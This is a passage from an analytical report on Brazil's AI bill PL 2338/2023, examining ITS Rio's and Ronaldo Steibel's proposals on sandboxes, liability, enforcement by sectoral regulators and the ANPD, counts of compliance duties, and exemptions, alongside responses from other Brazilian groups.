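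ITS Rio asked senators to change "may" to "must" in the bill's language on sandboxes, so that regulators would have to run at least one, with enough money and staff, and give small companies and start-ups priority. The AI Act already required each EU country to have at least one. Requiring one in Brazil would have mattered less than it seems, because the ANPD had opened a consultation on its own AI sandbox in 2023 without waiting for the law. Priority for small companies was the more useful request, since sandboxes have few places and large companies have more staff to prepare applications.

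Its last proposal was to widen the exemption for research. The bill exempted research and testing only if the system stayed off the market. ITS Rio wanted to exempt systems on the market too, as long as their purpose was exclusively scientific. It based this on the AI Act, but the European exemption covers systems "put into service" solely for research, which is not the same as selling them. A university that licensed a diagnostic tool to hospitals would probably not qualify even under ITS Rio's proposal, because the hospitals would use the tool to treat patients. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the institute's 2022 advice that the law should cover a system from the research stage onwards.

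### Idec and liability

The note made no proposal on who should pay when AI causes harm. Liability specialists had told the jurists at their own hearings that the bill should leave the subject out, but the jurists included it. Their draft made companies strictly liable for harm caused by high-risk systems, so a victim would not have to prove fault. Each supplier or operator would pay according to its part in the harm. For other systems, the draft presumed the company was at fault unless it could prove otherwise.

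Idec (2024), a Brazilian consumer institute, asked Gomes for strict and joint liability for all AI systems. Joint liability lets the victim claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. If a job applicant won a case over biased recruitment software but the firm that made it had gone bankrupt, the employer would have to pay everything under joint liability, whereas under the jurists' wording it might owe only its share. The rule would make less difference to shoppers and bank customers, whom the consumer code already protects in much the same way.

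Idec pointed out that companies have information that the people they harm lack. ITS Rio was more worried about what the law would cost small companies. It cited a European estimate that high-risk rules would take 4–5% of investment, and argued that start-ups would sell themselves to larger companies that could spread the expense. Idec's rule could add to that pressure because even the maker of a low-risk tool would need to insure against claims. But without the rule, people harmed by a start-up's mistakes would bear some of the losses themselves. In its note, ITS Rio did mention the European rule that companies in a sandbox stay liable for harm to others, and it did not object.

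### The request to publish the comments

On 17 May ITS Rio publicly asked the Senate to release all the comments on Gomes's text. The Senate had reported receiving more than 2,000 pages in the two-week consultation, and had since extended the deadline to 22 May. The committee's term now ran until 18 July. In its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024), ITS Rio asked the Senate to publish the first batch at once and the rest soon after the new deadline, so that people would have time to read them.

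The request relied heavily on precedent. The assembly that wrote the 1988 Constitution received more than 72,000 contributions, all now open to the public. The consultations on the Marco Civil and the draft data protection law published comments in real time. The jurists had published all 102 contributions they received in 2022. ITS Rio thought senators should be at least as open with the next round.

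These examples show a custom. The legal basis for the request is the access to information law, which applies to Congress as well as to ministries. ITS Rio added that data protection law was no obstacle because the comments concerned public policy. Some comments might have contained private addresses or telephone numbers, but the Senate could have removed those before publication.

It is unclear whether the Senate complied. Several organisations released their own comments, including ITS Rio, Idec and the groups behind a joint letter on face recognition from Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024). These helped readers who already knew where to look, but did not let them see what every company and association had asked for or compare those requests with the next version of the bill. In its technical note, ITS Rio had also asked for formal replies explaining which suggestions the Senate accepted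 and why, as Brazil's central bank gives in its consultations.

Senators kept the tiers in the text they passed, as Brasil de Fato reported. The Senate's record of the bill shows amendments filed as late as 10 December, the day of the vote, when their numbering reached 244. That day, party leaders also requested a special debate on the bill. ITS Rio is not known to have commented on the result.

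## 2025 and 2026: Steibel's proposals to the Chamber on enforcement and exemptions

Steibel spoke at the Chamber special committee's hearing on 6 August 2025 about who should enforce the AI law. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, classed 57% of that day's speakers as government, 29% as private sector and 14% as civil society, with no academics. Those shares are consistent with a panel of seven on which Steibel was the only civil society speaker.

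In his slides *O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas* ("the umbrella dilemma"), Steibel (2025) named three problems: fragmentation between sectoral authorities, the powers of the residual regulator, and market concentration. The umbrellas are presumably the regulators, which can overlap or leave a company uncovered. He offered deputies a line of new text for each of the first two problems, which concern enforcement. For market concentration, he proposed a list of exemptions much wider than the research exemption ITS Rio had requested in 2024.

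### "Invisible giants" and the risk grid

Steibel started with companies that few people associate with AI, such as the appliance maker Whirlpool, the food company Camil, the pharmacy chain Pague Menos and McDonald's. He chose them from those ranked 100 to 150 in the newspaper Valor Econômico's list of Brazil's largest companies, and called them "invisible giants". He also showed a table of company revenue by sector. Retail led with R$374 billion, followed by agribusiness with R$342 billion and electricity with R$336 billion. IT and telecommunications had R$121.7 billion of the R$2,807 billion total, about 4%.

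He seems to have meant that a law written with technology companies in mind would mostly bind other kinds of company. A supermarket that buys forecasting software, for example, also has duties under the bill. But revenue is a poor measure of how much AI a sector uses, and the table covers only part of the economy. It lists R$148 billion for oil and gas, less than a third of Petrobras's 2023 revenue, probably because it starts at tenth place. It lists R$16.5 billion for financial services, a fraction of one large bank's revenue, though banks use a great deal of AI. The broad point still holds, because technology companies would have a small share even if the table included the missing companies.

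Steibel then placed AI uses on a grid by sector (regulated or unregulated) and risk (high or low). For example, in regulated sectors, software that reads X-rays is high-risk, while a phone company's tool for scheduling antenna repairs is low-risk. Where there is no sectoral authority, recruitment software is high-risk and a supermarket's stock forecast is low-risk.

The last version of the grid includes the figure "90%" without a source or explanation. It may be the share of AI that is not high-risk, since ITS Rio's *100 IA* (2024) cited a European Commission estimate that about 10% of systems would be high-risk. But the same study found that 38 of the 110 Brazilian uses it examined (35%) could be high-risk under the Senate's text of June 2024. Neither the 10% nor the 35% is a reliable estimate for Brazil. ITS Rio warned that its sample did not reflect the market. It had searched specifically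 in fields such as health, and health applications made up 42% of the sample.

### When regulators disagree

The bill's definition of the SIA puts no member above another. Article 16 leaves the "technical and specific aspects" of high-risk AI to the sectoral authorities, and their rules prevail on some matters. But under article 25, the ANPD, the coordinating authority, sets criteria for impact assessments, following guidelines from a council of regulators called Cria. Article 33 lets the ANPD, working with the rest of the SIA, decide when the duties of general-purpose AI developers can be "simplified or waived".

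Anvisa could therefore decide which diagnostic tools are high-risk while the ANPD decides how a hospital must assess them. If Anvisa already requires a clinical study, the hospital needs to know whether that study also satisfies the ANPD. The bill requires the two agencies to cooperate, but neither can overrule the other.

Steibel compared this with two other designs. Article 33 of the jurists' draft made one authority the "central body" for applying the law and setting rules. For the EU's AI Act, he listed a board of national representatives, an advisory forum, a panel of scientific experts, and the authorities each country must name to supervise the market and to oversee the bodies that certify products. He left out the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models and the most centralised part of the European system. The EU also uses existing regulators,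 such as the financial supervisors that normally check the AI banks use.

Steibel proposed a new paragraph in article 1 under which sectoral authorities would prevail in their own fields, according to their existing legal powers. He did not ask deputies to bring back the jurists' central body. Because article 1 governs the whole law, the new paragraph would extend the sectoral authorities' priority beyond the matters in article 16. In the hospital's case, Anvisa could decide that the clinical study was enough.

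That would settle many disputes between the ANPD and a sectoral authority, but not those between two sectoral authorities, for example if a remote-surgery system raised questions for both Anvisa and Anatel. It would also do little about general-purpose AI, since a language model that writes both medical notes and loan letters belongs to no single sector. And it would make it harder to have common tests for bias or data quality, which Aranha had asked for in 2022, because each authority could replace them with its own.

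Like Steibel's amendment, slides from a hearing on 16 September 2025, published by Câmara dos Deputados, favor stronger sectoral authorities. The slides recommend a law of principles, with these authorities in the leading role once they have been trained. Steibel's amendment doesn't require training, so an authority without AI specialists would make the final decisions as soon as the law took effect.

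### The residual regulator

Article 47 makes the ANPD the regulator for sectors that have none of their own, with "full" power to write rules, inspect and punish. Retail, the largest sector in Steibel's table, has no agency comparable to Anvisa or Anatel. The ANPD, which Congress created to protect personal data, could therefore become the AI regulator for supermarkets, department stores and much of manufacturing.

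Steibel wanted to add that the ANPD would use this power "within the scope of its attributions". If those attributions are its duties under the LGPD, the ANPD could act on recruitment software, which processes applicants' personal data, but not on an AI system that uses no personal data. A driverless truck working inside a sugar cane mill, like those Steibel described in 2022, might then have no AI regulator. Labour inspectors could still check the site's safety, but they would have no clear power to enforce the AI law.

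If the attributions include everything that the AI law gives the ANPD, the amendment changes almost nothing, because article 47 is one of the provisions that give the agency power. Steibel presumably intended the narrower meaning, in which case deputies would also need to name someone to cover the gap, and he proposes nobody in his slides. A simpler amendment would have kept the ANPD's full power over high-risk systems and limited its power over the rest.

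### How heavy are the duties?

Steibel asks in one of his slides whether obligations slow innovation, and his first and last slides link to an ITS Rio report on the bill. The institute had made its most detailed case on that question in two studies that June. *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025) counted 68 duties in the Senate's text and 43 in the AI Act. Of the 68, 14 apply to any use of AI, 31 to high-risk uses, 9 to generative AI and 14 to the public sector. Half of the 68 apply to developers, distributors and the organisations that use the systems alike, whereas the AI Act puts most of its duties on developers.

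The institute described the study as preliminary, and its totals call for caution. Nine months earlier, ITS Rio's *Árvore Regulatória na União Europeia* (2024) had put the figures at 57 and 39. The Senate had changed its bill in between, but the AI Act was already law, so the higher European figure probably reflects a change in how ITS Rio counted. The count also gives equal weight to very different duties, such as a public body's duty to promote Portuguese language and culture and the duty to carry out an impact assessment.

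The 2024 report also gives a reason to doubt the comparison. It argues that the AI Act can only be understood alongside related European laws on data protection, consumer safety, digital markets and cybersecurity. The Brazilian total includes duties on privacy and on payment for copyrighted works, but the European total of 43 leaves out many of the equivalent European duties because they are in other laws, which companies operating in Europe must also obey.

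ITS Rio then applied its count of duties to the national AI plan. *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) examined 37 projects that the government wanted to start quickly and judged 20 of them likely to be high-risk. A project to transcribe remote consultations in the public health system could face all 68 duties, though that is the maximum for everyone involved in the project combined. ITS Rio called the duties "brakes" and argued that Congress and the government were working against each other. It also argued that the plan had set aside no money for compliance, but didn't estimate what compliance would cost.

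The study overstates the burden on harmless public projects. It adds all 14 public-sector duties to each one, but the institute's own table marks eight of the 14 as applying only to high-risk systems. An AI service for Brazilians abroad should therefore face at most 29 duties, not the 37 in the study. Some of the risk ratings are also doubtful. ITS Rio treated a project on retinal abnormalities as low-risk, although Malerbi had told senators in 2023 that an error in that kind of check could cause someone to lose their sight.

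Its point about public services is better. A public hospital would have more duties than a private one with the same software. There is a reason for some of these extra duties, since people who rely on the public system often cannot go elsewhere, but the government would have to pay for compliance.

### The exemptions

To counter market concentration, Steibel proposed exempting four kinds of AI from the law: AI that has just left a university, AI that has just started in a start-up, AI with limited risks that other rules already cover, and low-risk AI. His reasoning follows ITS Rio's argument about compliance costs in a 2024 note, where it warned that some university projects and early-stage companies would never get started.

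Steibel wanted the exemptions in article 1, paragraph 1, which lists the systems to which the law "does not apply", such as those solely for national defence. The law imposes no duties for a system on that list, however dangerous it is.

Two products illustrate the difference: a tool that sorts patients by urgency in a private hospital's emergency room, and a supermarket chain's forecast of how much rice to order. The Senate's text narrowed the jurists' health category to tools that assist with diagnoses and medical procedures where there is a relevant risk to people. The triage tool would very probably fall into this category, because an error could leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. It could be subject to up to 45 duties by ITS Rio's count, about 30 of them on the hospital.

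The stock forecast is in the lowest tier, where ITS Rio counts 14 duties. Five are about copyright and wouldn't apply, because the chain would train the forecast on its own sales figures. Nor would the five that protect people affected by a system, because an order for rice affects nobody's rights. The other four are to document the level of risk, prevent prohibited uses, keep the system secure and report serious incidents.

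| Illustration | Senate's text | With Steibel's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Triage tool from an established company | High-risk duties; Anvisa handles technical aspects and the ANPD sets criteria for impact assessments | High-risk duties; Anvisa's rules prevail |
| The same tool from a new start-up | The same duties and regulators | Outside the AI law |
| Supermarket's stock forecast | General duties; the ANPD supervises as residual regulator | Outside the AI law |

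The start-up exemption, as Steibel worded it, would free a high-risk system from every duty in the AI law. It would also lift the bans, which are in the same law. The start-up would still have to follow the consumer code and the LGPD, and Anvisa's rules if its tool counted as a medical device. But the hospital would not have to assess the tool's impact under the AI law, and patients would lose that law's rights to an explanation and human review.

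The slide gives only headings, so Steibel may have had something narrower in mind. It doesn't say how long a product counts as new or whether the exemption ends once a thousand hospitals have bought it. Without such limits, a large company could develop a risky product under the exemption by setting up a new subsidiary. Regulatory sandboxes, which ITS Rio had supported since 2022, suit this problem better because their lighter rules come with supervision and an end date.

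The low-risk exemption is easier to defend, and it would mostly spare the supermarket paperwork. But somebody has to decide which systems are low-risk. If the law does not apply to such systems, a developer could classify its own product as low-risk, and the ANPD might have no power to ask why. The exemption would also remove some rights that companies can respect at little expense. Article 5 gives everyone the right to know when they are dealing with AI, whatever the level of risk. Under the exemption, a shop could stop telling customers that its chatbot is a machine. Deputies could avoid both problems by keeping article 5 and a short risk record for all systems and dropping the other general duties.

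### The case for the Senate's design

Three weeks before the hearing, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, had argued that the bill was already flexible. Two of them had a stake in it, since Mendes was the jurists' rapporteur and Bioni's organisation had worked on the AI bills since 2021. The three contrasted Brazil's reliance on existing agencies with the EU's AI Office and Spain's separate AI agency. They wrote that an automatic irrigation system would need neither an impact assessment nor the ability to explain its decisions, whereas a system that decides who gets social benefits would face stricter requirements.

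Steibel would probably agree with that result. He disagrees with Bioni and colleagues about whether the irrigation system should have a few general duties or none, and about how far the ANPD should coordinate the agencies. But Bioni and colleagues are too generous when they describe the bill as acting mainly after the fact. ITS Rio's table includes a duty to assess high-risk systems before they go on the market, so a developer would bear that cost before its first sale.

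They also wanted to address market concentration differently, by giving Cade, Brazil's competition authority, a stronger role in the SIA so that it could act against AI monopolies. This is closer to ITS Rio's 2024 request for faster antitrust procedures. Unlike an exemption for start-ups, Cade could stop a large company from buying its rivals or cutting off their access to computing power. But Cade cannot make compliance cheaper for a company with three employees, so deputies could reasonably adopt some version of both ideas.

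Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) took almost the opposite position to Steibel on sectoral authorities. The group wanted to remove their power to write rules on how companies carry out impact assessments. A common procedure would let a company that sells the same software to hospitals and banks prepare one kind of assessment, and would let regulators compare the results. It would probably also miss things that a health regulator would look for. The group also wanted fewer gaps in the law's scope, and proposed that even defence systems, which the bill exempts, should respect due process and the law's principles.

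The anthropologist Isabela Kalil makes a broader objection to exemptions in *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica*. Kalil uses the term "regulatory dumping" for technology companies spending most on safety where the rules are strict and leaving people in countries like Brazil with weaker protection. Kalil does not discuss Steibel's amendments, but the idea is relevant to them because his list does not limit the start-up exemption to Brazilian companies. A foreign start-up could test a risky product on Brazilians before it was ready to meet European rules. Restricting the exemption to Brazilian companies would prevent that, but an untested local product would be no safer for Brazilian patients.

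### The government's bill of December 2025

When the hearings ended in September 2025, it was still undecided whether to create a new regulator. Rodrigues and colleagues recorded proposals to create one and proposals to strengthen the ANPD and Anatel instead. On 8 December, the government sent Congress a separate bill to set up the SIA. According to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), from Brazil's national institute of lawyers (IAB), the ANPD had by then become a full regulatory agency. The new bill adds a Brazilian AI Council and two committees to the system and changes parts of PL 2338/2023.

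A separate bill makes legal sense because under the constitution only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise federal executive bodies, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. Someone fined under the AI law could have challenged the ANPD's new powers on that ground. The government's bill lowers that risk, but deputies have to fit any changes to the regulators' powers, including those Steibel proposes, to two texts. His proposed exemptions concern what the AI law covers, so they would have the same effect whichever bill created the SIA.

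ITS Rio stayed involved in the wider debate in 2026. Senado Federal (2026) lists Sérgio Branco, a co-founder and director of the institute, among the speakers at a Senate hearing held by early August. The culture ministry's copyright secretary was also on the panel, so the hearing probably dealt more with creative works than with enforcement. Steibel is not known to have published fuller wording for his exemptions since he presented them to the Chamber.
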